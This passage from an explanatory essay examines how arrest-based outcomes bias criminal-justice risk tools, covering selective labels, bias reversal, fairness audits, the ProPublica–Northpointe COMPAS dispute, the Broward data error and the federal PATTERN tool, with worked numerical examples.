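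Dropping a feature will usually make a tool look less accurate on the records. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make a related argument in response to critics who say that changes meant to make COMPAS fairer reduce its accuracy and so put the public at risk. They argue that accuracy at predicting rearrest is the wrong measure of that risk. By the theorem, measured accuracy can fall while predictions of reoffending improve. Whether this would happen with COMPAS depends on how its features relate to offending, which cannot be determined from the arrest data.

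### Choosing the features to drop

The theorem gives designers a condition to check but no practical method for picking features. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, propose a method and test it on 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They treated the admissions officers' real scores as the truth, added an artificial advantage for men, and fitted models to the altered scores.

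Models that used the full text of the applications picked up the bias, because the text revealed gender almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.996). Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs lowered the AUC only to 0.812. The researchers then tried the reverse, starting from a list of 396 things that admissions officers consider relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations. A model limited to this list predicted the altered scores less accurately than a model with everything, but predicted the real scores more accurately. It also selected more women and a stronger class.

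Isley and colleagues attribute this success to officers relying almost entirely on the items on the list when they score applications, so the rest of the text adds little about the true score. Such a list would be much harder to write for reoffending, because parole experts would surely include prior arrests and convictions, which depend on policing. Isley and colleagues also warn that a biased outcome can distort the weights of legitimate features.

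Removing a man's address from a risk tool's data may not hide where he lives, because his school or employer could still reveal it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compares several datasets and finds that label bias caused the most unfairness in those where other features strongly revealed a person's group.

Another approach is to test the finished tool for unwanted shortcuts. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) sets up a test of whether COMPAS scores predict rearrest better than they predict being under 25. If they don't, the tool may be doing little more than identifying young defendants. But the test still treats rearrest as an acceptable outcome to predict, a choice the paper describes as open to debate. If a designer replaced age with patrol levels, a tool that relied heavily on them could pass because they predict rearrest, but passing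 would not show how well it predicts reoffending.

### The case for using every feature

Many statisticians would object that if a forecast is accurate, it doesn't matter why its predictors work. In *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court*, Berk, Bleich and colleagues (2014) write that forecasters can be very accurate without understanding how the predictors relate to the outcome. They recommend treating forecasting and explanation as separate tasks.

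Medicine has a similar tradition. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (Manski, 2021) describes a long-standing consensus that doctors should use every observed characteristic with predictive power. *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, 2022) gives a formal argument for it. Suppose a doctor wants the best expected health for each patient and has to choose a treatment without knowing for certain who is ill. Any characteristic that changes the probability of illness can improve some of these choices, and the doctor loses nothing by knowing it when it doesn't change the best treatment. This holds for race even if race is only a crude stand-in for income, ancestry or something else.

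The argument is sound if the model predicts illness itself. Manski and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that bias can arise when a model predicts a substitute for the outcome of interest, and the gap between the substitute and that outcome depends on a characteristic such as race. The recorded outcome in a risk tool is such a substitute.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) examines diabetes risk using survey data. The survey included blood tests, which identified people with diabetes even if no doctor had diagnosed them. A model that used age and body mass index but not race underestimated the risk for Asian patients. For example, it estimated a slim 30-year-old Asian patient's risk at about 1.15%, when the true figure was close to 2%. Screening is worthwhile above 1.5%, so the model would have wrongly advised against it. Adding race and ethnicity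 to the model fixed the problem.

The researchers then fitted a model with the same features to doctors' diagnoses alone. It underestimated the risk for every group, and the error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may be less likely to have been diagnosed because they have less access to care. Adding race, which had corrected the scores when the outcome was accurate, could not correct them when the outcome depended on who saw a doctor.

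Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also point out that recidivism tools that ignore gender overestimate the risk for women. This is a good reason to add gender if men and women who reoffend are about equally likely to get a record. If police detect a smaller share of women's offences than of men's, some of the apparent overestimate arises because the records miss more of women's reoffending.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra features help, or at least do no harm, if the recorded outcome equals the true one plus random noise that is independent of every feature. The noise then shifts everyone's score by the same amount, so a feature that improves predictions of the recorded outcome also improves predictions of the true one.

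Undetected crime is not noise of this kind, because police can miss an offence only if someone has committed one. But the formula gives the same result if police detect reoffending at the same rate, d, for everyone and make no false arrests. Adding a feature then changes the error for reoffending by −d(2 − d) times the variance in true risk that the feature reveals among people with the same X. The feature therefore never increases the error, even if police catch only one reoffender in ten.

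The all-features view is therefore reasonable for some predictions in criminal justice. Berk and colleagues predicted whether defendants would miss a court date after release. The court knows who turned up, so it records nearly every absence, and patrols make little difference to detection. Patrols could still affect who becomes a defendant. Forecasts of new offences are different because patrols affect which offences are detected.

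Researchers can also easily slip from predicting records to making claims about behaviour. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) describes a probation tool with 17 features. Four account for about half of its fit: age, the number of prior jail sentences, how recently police arrested the person for a violent crime, and the age at first arrest. The paper says people with an early first arrest began their criminal activities at an earlier age, although it adds that "no causal claims are implied because an algorithm is not a model". Some of these people may instead have grown up where police arrested more children.

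### Models that include the hidden outcome

A designer who drops neighbourhood avoids one error but also discards information it could provide about detection. She can instead include actual offending in the model as a hidden variable and model explicitly how offences become records. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) do this with Bayesian statistics in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*. In a Bayesian model, the researcher starts with a prior for each unknown number, which describes how plausible she finds its possible values. She then uses the data to narrow these down as far as they allow.

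Mikhaeil and colleagues applied the method to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' linear model, with behaviour as the hidden variable. Whatever the value of β, the Bayesian model predicted behaviour more accurately than the short and long regressions. It was nearly as accurate as a regression fitted to the true behaviour. Its errors were unrelated to neighbourhood, while the short and long regressions made systematic errors for people in heavily policed areas.

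However, Mikhaeil and colleagues gave the model a lot of accurate information in advance. The arrest data alone cannot determine every unknown, so some of the priors had to be narrow. Because they had simulated the data, the researchers knew the true values of β and of the effect of behaviour on arrests, and they centred the priors on those values. They also treated the amount of unexplained variation in behaviour as known. When they deliberately used wrong values, the predictions got worse, and a wrong value of β also brought back the systematic errors by neighbourhood. So the method works well if the researcher already knows roughly how crime differs between neighbourhoods, which is a large part of what people disagree about.

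Diabetes is again an easier case. Mikhaeil and colleagues fitted a model to doctors' diagnoses and assumed that people without insurance need worse symptoms to get a diagnosis. To decide how much worse, they used outside research that found 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. They also assumed that nobody gets a diagnosis by mistake. When they checked the predictions against blood tests, the model was well calibrated for both groups, whereas ordinary regressions on diagnoses underestimated the risk.

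The blood tests made it possible to estimate how many cases doctors miss and to check the result against the true outcome. Criminology has no test as reliable. Mikhaeil and colleagues accept that predictions of crime depend on assumptions that nobody can test, but they argue that ordinary regressions on arrests also depend on such assumptions, which are just left unstated.

Other methods require similar assumptions. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) lets a designer write rules for how a true label turns into a biased one, with a probability for each kind of error. One possible simplifying assumption is that the labels are always correct for one group. That might be a fair approximation for some loan decisions, but for rearrest it would mean that police catch every reoffender in that group and never arrest an innocent person in it, which the arrest rates in the 16 states rule out.

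When a researcher doesn't know the right assumption, Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend trying a range of them to see how much the predictions change. In Northside and Southside, the ranking depends on the ratio she assumes between Northside's detection rate and Southside's. The true ratio is two. If she divides the scores by rates with a ratio between about 1.9 and 2.6, the AUC for reoffending is 0.54, the best possible with these features. Outside that range, the AUC is at most 0.53 and slightly below that of prior arrest alone, so she would do better to leave neighbourhood out.

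## Outcomes that are known only for people who were released

When judges jail some defendants until trial, a researcher testing a risk tool has outcomes only for those released, a problem called selective labels. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Selective Labels Problem* that the released defendants are not a random sample, which makes the tool harder to evaluate.

Defendants who wait for trial in jail have no outcome in the data. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) reports that New York City judges released 72% of defendants before trial between 2008 and 2013, so 28% of the outcomes were missing. Researchers can count these missing outcomes, but they can't count the wrong outcomes that cause label bias, where the data has a 0 instead of a 1 for a person who reoffended undetected.

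### Defendants who look alike on paper

Judges try to release the safer defendants, and they rely partly on things that never enter the data, such as how a defendant behaves at the hearing. If judges released people at random, the missing outcomes would do little harm, because the released defendants would resemble the rest.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, so a tool gives them all the same score. The judge jails 40 who seem hostile at their hearings and releases the other 60. Of those released, 6 have a new arrest. If she had released the 40 she jailed, 20 of them would have had a new arrest. If the tool is fitted to released defendants, that score will be 10%, and it will look well calibrated when tested on released defendants. But if the judge trusted the score and released all 100, 26 would have a new arrest.

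A tool can also overstate the danger of releasing people who were held. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, point out that this can happen when officials deny release for unrecorded reasons associated with lower risk.

If judges used only recorded facts, a standard correction called inverse probability weighting could work. Suppose judges release one in five defendants who have ten prior arrests. The researcher counts each of those released five times, to represent the four who were detained as well. Laqueur and Copus say this requires that no unrecorded information affects both release and risk, and that everyone has a real chance of release.

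The second condition can fail even when the first one holds. If every judge jails defendants with a certain kind of record, there are no released defendants with that record to count extra times in their place. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes filling in outcomes for such cases by assuming that experts who consistently agree are right. For bail, that would mean recording a failure for people who were never released. This might improve a tool meant to imitate good judges, but it would not help a researcher find out whether the judges are wrong.

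### Learning from lenient judges

In some courts, chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. The lenient judges release some defendants whom the strict ones would have jailed. Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced a method called contraction that uses this difference.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people and the strict judge releases 700. To test a tool at the strict judge's release rate, a researcher ranks the lenient judge's 900 by their scores and pretends to jail the 200 with the highest. She knows what happened to the remaining 700 because the lenient judge released them. If 90 of them have a new arrest, compared with 140 of the strict judge's 700, the tool performs better than the strict judge, because 50 fewer people are arrested again for the same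 number released.

Contraction can test a tool only on people whom the most lenient judge released, so in the example it leaves out the 100 defendants whom even she jailed. Laqueur and Copus note that this limit is much tighter for parole. If the most lenient member of a board releases 40% of prisoners, the method can't check the tool's accuracy for the other 60%.

Another approach is to extrapolate from lenient judges. Arnold and colleagues imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone assigned to her. The share of her released defendants who go on to misbehave would be close to the average for all defendants. New York has no such judge, but some judges there release 85% or more of their defendants, and we can estimate that average by extending the trend in their results.

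Suppose 24% of released defendants are arrested again when judges release 60% of their caseload, 26% when they release 70%, 28% when they release 80%, and 30% when they release 90%. A straight line through these points reaches 32% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimated rate if everyone were released. The people jailed by a judge who releases 80% must then have an average risk of 48%, because 80% × 28% + 20% × 48% = 32%.

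The answer depends on the shape of the line beyond the most lenient judge, where there are no data. The method also assumes that judges affect defendants' conduct only by releasing or jailing them. If lenient judges also gave people more help getting to court, for example, the line would partly reflect that help.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used judge assignment to study the judges' decisions. They attributed two-thirds of the gap between White and Black release rates in New York to disparate impact, meaning that judges released White defendants more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

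Arnold and colleagues later applied the method to a risk tool. They fitted an ordinary regression to data on released defendants, using 12 features such as prior convictions and type of charge, to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. The tool's scores were 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same misconduct potential.

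Correcting for the missing outcomes reduced the tool's average squared error by about 12.5%. But the racial gap hardly changed, because most of it came from the features. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than White defendants with the same misconduct potential. When the researchers subtracted such differences from the features before fitting the model, the gap disappeared, and the error was still 12.1% lower than the uncorrected tool's.

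These methods estimate what would have been recorded for people who were not released. "Misconduct potential" here means whether the defendant would miss court or have a new arrest if released. As far as arrests go, a White man who would sell drugs on bail without getting caught has the same misconduct potential as a Black man who would commit no offence. A tool that gives the two men equal scores passes the test. Judge assignment can't correct this, because the same police make the arrests whichever judge hears the case.

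### How biased searches can lower a group's scores

People often assume that a tool fitted to the results of biased decisions must repeat the bias. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that under certain conditions it does the opposite. Their main example is a model that predicts which pedestrians are carrying contraband, fitted to records of police searches. The result needs three assumptions:

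- **Selective labels:** The data show whether someone had contraband only if an officer searched him.
- **Taste-based discrimination:** Officers act as if searching a Black pedestrian brought them an extra benefit, so they search Black people on weaker suspicion than White people.
- **Unobservables:** Officers notice signs of risk, such as a person's behaviour, that do not enter the data.

Suppose Group A and Group B each have 1,000 people who look the same in the data. In each group, half the people have a 10% chance of carrying contraband and half have a 50% chance. Officers can tell which half a person belongs to by watching him. They search only the riskier half of Group A, but they search everyone in Group B because they are biased against it.

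| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People carrying contraband | 300 | 300 |
| People searched | 500 | 1,000 |
| Searches that find contraband | 250 | 300 |
| Estimated risk, from searched people only | 50% | 30% |
| Estimated risk, with unsearched people coded as clean | 25% | 30% |

A model fitted to the searched people gives Group A a score of 50% and Group B a score of 30%, although the true figure is 30% for both. If police used these scores to decide whom to search, they would favour Group B, the group that officers had been biased against. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

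The proof splits the rate of contraband among searched people into two parts. The first is the true average for everyone with the same recorded features. The second is the extra risk among the people officers chose to search, which was visible to officers but not recorded. In Group A, the true average is 30%, and the extra risk adds 20 percentage points. As officers grow more biased against a group, they search more people who look harmless, so the extra risk shrinks, reaching zero when they search everyone.

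The theorem compares more biased officers with less biased ones, and Rambachan and Roth do not claim that the resulting scores are fair. The effect depends on officers being good at noticing risk, though it still holds if their judgement contains a moderate amount of random error. If officers had chosen 500 people from Group A by lottery, about 30% would have had contraband, and the two groups would have had the same score.

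Real risk tools usually leave out race. This makes no difference if the remaining features reveal a person's race perfectly. If they reveal it imperfectly, Rambachan and Roth show that the gap between the groups' average scores can increase or decrease as officers become more biased.

### The same searches with the blanks coded as zero

The last row of the table uses the same searches but keeps everyone in the data and counts unsearched people as clean. The estimate for Group A falls to 25%, because officers missed 50 people there who were carrying contraband. They missed nobody in Group B, which now has the higher score. Rambachan and Roth call this bias inheritance, and they prove that with this coding, more bias against a group never lowers its scores. The same is true of a model that predicts whom officers will search. In the example, that model would give the groups scores of 50% and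 100%.

A risk tool that treats "not rearrested" as "did not reoffend" uses this second coding. A man without a new arrest is coded 0 whether police investigated him and found nothing or never investigated him. Detection has the same role here as the search in the example. Bias reversal is therefore no defence against the charge that a tool fitted to rearrests repeats biased policing. Rambachan and Roth assume that a search measures contraband without bias, which rules out officers who plant evidence or ignore it.

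Both mechanisms can affect a single tool. Outcomes are missing for people whom judges detain, and people who reoffend without being caught are recorded as not reoffending. Suppose half the people in each of two groups have a 10% chance of reoffending if released, and half have a 50% chance. Judges release everyone in the first group but only the low-risk half of the second, so 30% of the released people in the first group reoffend and 10% in the second. If police arrest 25% of those who reoffend in the first group and 75% in the second, the rearrest rate is 7.5% in both. The tool therefore gives the two groups the same score. They do have the same average risk, but that risk is 30%, four times the score. If police then evened out their patrols, the second group would look much safer than the first.

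Rambachan and Roth illustrated their theorems with records from stop-and-frisk, a New York programme that let police stop, question and search people on the street. The records cover more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013, and they used only those of Black and non-Hispanic White pedestrians. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object, as information available to the officer but not included in the model.

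They first used some of the searches to estimate each person's chance of carrying contraband, based on the stated reason among other information. From the remaining searches, they removed those of people whose estimated chance was below a threshold, as if those searches had never happened. They set a lower threshold for Black people and varied the two thresholds so that half of these searches always remained, while the Black share of them rose from 80% to 95%.

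As the simulated bias grew, a model fitted to the remaining searches placed fewer Black people in the riskier half. The model placed more Black people there when the researchers counted cancelled searches as finding nothing, and so did a model that predicted the search decision. These effects can therefore appear with realistic features, but the simulation is not evidence that New York's officers followed such a rule, since the researchers chose both the rule and the hidden information.

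### Fairness adjustments based on skewed data

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, also studied stop-and-frisk but found that bias persisted. They looked at tools that designers had adjusted for fairness by giving each racial group its own cutoff, so that the tools wrongly flag the same share of innocent people in each. Designers can check this only among people in the data, and the innocent people there may differ from innocent people in general.

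Suppose two groups each have 1,000 innocent people. Police stop only the 200 who look riskiest on recorded features in the first group, but stop all 1,000 in the second. A designer sets the cutoffs so that the tool wrongly flags 10% of the innocent people in each group's data, which is 20 people in the first group and 100 in the second. If police then use the tool on everyone, it will wrongly flag 2% of the innocent people in the first group and 10% in the second. The second group, which police used to stop on weak grounds, bears most of the errors even though the error rates in the data are equal.

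Kallus and Zhou fitted a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon, and adjusted it so that it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the stop records. They then reweighted the records to match the population of each police precinct. The estimated share of innocent people targeted across the city was 11% for non-Hispanic White people, 14% to 15% for Black people and 20% for White Hispanic people. A stricter adjustment, which also equalised the share of armed people the model missed, narrowed the gap between the two White groups to 15% and 22%.

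The reweighting assumes that the 30 possible reasons for suspicion among the model's features are equally common among stopped people and among all residents of the same race in the same precinct. This is a strong assumption because police presumably stopped people partly for showing such signs. The city-wide percentages are therefore rough.

The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions. Kallus and Zhou assume that officers act only on recorded features, so the risk scores are right for each kind of person and only the cutoffs are wrong. In Rambachan and Roth's model, officers also use unrecorded information, which distorts the scores. Real officers surely do some of both, so knowing that police were biased against a group is not enough to predict the direction of a tool's errors.

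### Comparisons with judges and parole boards

Even a flawed tool could be worth using if judges do worse without it. Liu and colleagues call what would happen without a tool the "bureaucratic counterfactual". For bail, that is the judge's discretion. The best-known comparison of judges with a model is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, who studied bail in New York. They fitted a model to people released by strict judges and tested it on the larger group released by lenient ones.

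*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) summarises the finding that judges could in principle jail 42% fewer people, with no increase in crime, by jailing the riskiest people first. Black and Hispanic people, who make up nine in ten of those in jail, would benefit most. The 2018 paper also reports that using the model could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities.

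Prediction tools have a much smaller advantage over people in some other tests. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which Dressel and Farid asked 400 people online to read short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would commit another crime within two years. Their average accuracy was 62%, compared with 65% for COMPAS. But people reading short descriptions are a poor substitute for a judge who meets the defendant, and comparing accuracy on a fixed set of cases does not show what would happen if a tool changed who went to jail.

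For parole, Laqueur and Copus compared a model with the New York State Board of Parole. From 2012 to 2015 the board held hearings for 19,713 men in their study and released only about one in five, so most outcomes were missing. The researchers fitted a model with 91 features to 4,168 of the released men to predict any arrest, and any arrest for a violent felony, within three years. They had no data on which board members heard each case, so they couldn't use contraction and made three checks instead.

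They first looked for signs that the board was acting on damaging facts missing from the data. If it was, the men it turned down should have done worse at their next hearing than their records predicted, but two years later they had not.

The next check used 6,784 men who were refused parole by the board and later left prison when their sentences expired. The model predicted their overall arrests accurately and slightly underestimated their arrests for violence. This is direct evidence about people the board considered unsuitable for release. However, they were older by then and may have had less supervision than men on parole, which would affect their chance of arrest.

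Finally, the board's release rate rose from an average of 20% to 31% in 2017, for reasons that seem unrelated to the prisoners' risk. The model predicted violent rearrests accurately in this larger group over one year and slightly underestimated other arrests. This test still excludes the 69% whom the board refused in 2017.

Laqueur and Copus then assumed that everyone the board refused to release was twice as risky as the model predicted. Even so, they estimated that the board could have released more than twice as many people without raising the arrest rate, or released the same number and roughly halved the arrest rate. Either change could also have removed racial disparities in release. Missing outcomes alone are therefore unlikely to explain the model's advantage. But part of that advantage may reflect different aims, because the model predicts only arrests, while the board may also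 consider how serious the original crime was.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes new methods by Ben-Michael and others that refine the rules of thumb for evaluating tools under selective labels, with a demonstration in criminal justice.

A simulated gain also assumes that judges will follow the tool. Liu and colleagues note that officials who disagree with a tool's goals may ignore it. They cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention in New Jersey after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment in 2017, but caution that the effect of such tools is hard to isolate because they are often introduced alongside other reforms.

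Better estimates for people in jail would not correct the false zeros, which are people recorded as not reoffending because police didn't catch them. Suppose a judge and a tool each choose 100 people to jail from the same 1,000 defendants. The tool picks 100 people from heavily policed streets. If released, 50 of them would reoffend, and police would catch 25. The judge picks 100 people from elsewhere. If released, 60 of them would reoffend, and police would catch 15. Measured by arrests, the tool's choices look better, by 25 to 15, but the judge's choices stop ten more people from reoffending.

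None of these studies shows that judges have such an advantage. Judges read the same arrest histories that the tools use, and may give them more weight than the tools do.

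## Audits that test the tools against arrest and conviction records

A standard fairness audit compares a tool's predictions with people's later arrest or conviction records, separately for each group. Auditors usually report the false positive and false negative rates. Many also report the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are later arrested or convicted. If that share is the same in every group, the tool has predictive parity.

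All three measures use the recorded outcome in place of the true one, so an even-handed tool can fail an audit if reoffending is detected more often in one place than another. Suppose Northside and Southside each have 1,000 people, of whom 400 reoffend. In each place the tool flags 360 people, of whom 240 reoffend and 120 do not. As before, 50% of those who reoffend are detected in Northside and 25% in Southside, whether or not the tool flagged them.

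| | Reoffending, both places | Arrest records, Northside | Arrest records, Southside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 240 of 360 (67%) | 120 of 360 (33%) | 60 of 360 (17%) |
| False positive rate | 120 of 600 (20%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 300 of 900 (33%) |
| False negative rate | 160 of 400 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

An auditor with only the arrest records would conclude that a flag is twice as reliable in Northside as in Southside and that the tool is too harsh on Southside. If the designer then raised the cutoff for Southside, the tool would start to miss more reoffenders there than in Northside. A tool can also pass an audit it should fail. For example, the neighbourhood scores of 20% and 10% would pass a calibration test.

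In the opinion piece *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) criticize most AI audits for beginning after an institution has chosen what to predict. Their example is a health tool that predicted costs as a stand-in for illness. They describe it as "competently predicting the wrong thing". A target closer to medical need would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. They want auditors to name the substitute outcome and justify using it. Auditors of recidivism tools have mostly used the outcome chosen by the tools' designers.

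### ProPublica, Northpointe and COMPAS

The public argument about these tools started with *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues for the news organisation ProPublica. They obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people whom police had arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They then checked who was charged with a new crime within two years, because the makers of COMPAS used the same benchmark.

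Northpointe classed COMPAS scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica counted everyone at 5 or above as a predicted reoffender, and 61% of them had a new arrest. The separate score for violence did much worse, since only 20% of the people it flagged were later charged with a violent crime.

COMPAS was wrong about Black and White defendants roughly equally often, but it tended to make different kinds of errors for each group. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports that among defendants with no new charge, COMPAS had flagged 44.8% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants. Among those with a new charge, it had failed to flag 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of White defendants.

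ProPublica also ran a regression to see whether differences in criminal history, later recidivism, age and gender explained the gap. After these adjustments, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score for general risk and 77% more likely to get one for violence.

The article opens with two people arrested for petty theft. COMPAS gave a score of 8 to an 18-year-old Black woman who had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and a 3 to a 41-year-old White man with convictions for armed robbery. Two years later he was in prison for another theft and she had no new charges, so the article concludes that the algorithm had the pair "exactly backward". His imprisonment is strong evidence that he reoffended. The evidence that she did not, like the evidence for everyone else in the study without a new charge, is only that the records don't show one.

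Northpointe replied in 2016 that ProPublica had picked the wrong measures. As Barenstein recounts, the company pointed to similar accuracy for the two groups (63.8% for Black defendants and 67.0% for White ones) and to how often people with the same label were charged again. In ProPublica's data, 63% of the Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged had a new charge, as did 59% of the White ones. These rates are close to predictive parity, which is calibration applied to everyone above one cutoff instead of to each score.

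Each side has a good argument for its measure. A judge doesn't know what a defendant will do, so she needs "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant. But a defendant who will stay out of trouble cares about his chance of being labeled high risk anyway, and that chance was nearly twice as high if he was Black.

### Why a tool could not satisfy both sides

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in 2016 that the two measures are tied together by arithmetic. Write p for the share of a group with the recorded outcome, and PPV, FPR and FNR for the positive predictive value and the two error rates. Among N people, the tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives:

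FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group are rearrested, compared with 300 of 1,000 in another, and the tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both. In the first group, it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200, so its false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%. In the second, it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 120, so the rate is 120 out of 700, or 17%. Raising the second group's rate to 40% without changing its FNR would mean wrongly flagging 280 people, which would lower the PPV for that group to 39%. Jon Kleinberg and two co-authors proved a similar result for calibration in the same year.

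So ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about COMPAS, and a designer has to choose which kind of equality to give up. Many researchers concluded that unequal false positive rates are weak evidence of bias, because they partly reflect how common the outcome is in each group. I think this is correct but incomplete, because p in the formula is a recorded rate, which depends on who gets arrested and convicted.

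Groups that reoffend equally can have different recorded rates, as Northside and Southside do. In that case policing causes the conflict between the criteria, which would disappear if police detected offences equally in both places. If the groups really do reoffend at different rates, no change in policing would remove the conflict. The Broward data cannot show which case applies. Only later re-analyses, which allow for hidden reoffenders, addressed that question.

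### An error in the Broward data

For three years, researchers used ProPublica's dataset as a standard test bed without noticing that it contained too many people with new charges. Barenstein found the problem by plotting the date of each person's COMPAS assessment.

ProPublica collected charges up to the end of March 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. It correctly dropped the people assessed after that date who had no new charge, but mistakenly kept the 998 who had one. Removing them cuts the sample from 7,214 to 6,216 and the two-year rate of new charges from 45.1% to 36.2%.

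| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New charge within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| New charge despite a low score | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 62.4% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

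ProPublica's main finding holds after the correction. The false positive rate is calculated only from people without a new charge, whom the error did not affect. The false negative rate barely changes because the 998 extra people had much the same scores as the other recidivists. Northpointe's figures change more. In the corrected data, about half of the White defendants whom COMPAS flagged had no new charge, and the gap in predictive value between the groups grows from 4 points to 6. Northpointe had used the same faulty data in its defence and missed the error too.

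The correction barely changes COMPAS's accuracy (65.4% before, 65.8% after), but it makes that accuracy less impressive. A prediction that nobody would have a new charge is right 55% of the time in the published data and 64% of the time in the corrected data. For White defendants in the corrected data, this prediction is slightly more accurate than COMPAS.

Barenstein corrected the sample but still measured recidivism by new charges. The corrected rates are better estimates of who faced new charges in Broward County, but like the old ones, they don't measure offences that never led to a charge.

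### Two features against 137 questions

Dressel and Farid, who ran the experiment with online volunteers, also tested how much of COMPAS's questionnaire was necessary. In 2018 they fitted a model to the Broward data using only two features, age and the number of prior convictions. It was right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. They used the dataset before anyone had found the error in it, so the exact figures are out of date, but the comparison probably still holds because both predictors were tested on the same people.

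The result shows that the extra questions in the company's secret formula added little or nothing to the prediction of new charges in Broward at that cutoff. It doesn't show that reoffending is equally hard to predict, because undetected crime limits how accurate any tool can look.

A perfect tool for Northside would flag exactly the 400 people who will reoffend. Police catch 200 of them, so measured against arrests, the tool would have an accuracy of 80%, an AUC of 0.875 and a false positive rate of 25%, despite making no mistakes. A much cruder tool would also lose accuracy, but less, so the records understate the difference between the two. The crude tool would also regain some accuracy if one of its features, such as prior convictions, tracks policing.

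### PATTERN in US federal prisons

Federal law requires the US government to keep auditing PATTERN, the recidivism prediction tool that came out of the First Step Act of 2018. PATTERN scores federal prisoners on 15 items, such as age, criminal history, conduct in prison and completed programmes. Eligible prisoners with a minimum or low risk level can earn 15 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of participation in programmes, while those at medium or high risk earn 10.

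Two outside criminologists carried out the newest revalidation, the *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), for the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' official list, *AG Reports on FSA*, showed no later one in January 2026. The same version of the tool, 1.3, was still current that month, according to *Federal Prisons*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

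The reviewers followed 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. They defined general recidivism as any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years, excluding traffic offences other than drunk driving. This can include people sent back for breaking supervision rules. Violent recidivism meant a new arrest for a violent offence. The general recidivism rate was 46.8% for men and 31.4% for women, and the violent recidivism rate was 18.9% for men and 5.5% for women.

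PATTERN ranks people better than most such tools. With scores from the last assessment before release, the AUC for general recidivism was 0.775 for men and 0.776 for women, and for violence it was 0.770 for men and 0.745 for women. These figures are close to the range of 0.75 to 0.79 in the *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), so the tool ranks newer groups of prisoners about as well.

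Its calibration by race is worse. The last column of the table shows how far each group's rate of general recidivism was above or below that of White men with the same score. "Flagged" means a medium or high risk level.

| Men | AUC | New arrest or return | Flagged men who failed | False positive rate | Difference from White men at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.80 | 43% | 72% | 19% | – |
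| Black | 0.75 | 50% | 66% | 41% | −6.6 points |
| Hispanic | 0.77 | 42% | 66% | 23% | −4.3 points |
| Asian | 0.86 | 28% | 67% | 12% | −9.3 points |
| Native American | 0.73 | 72% | 83% | 41% | +12.5 points |

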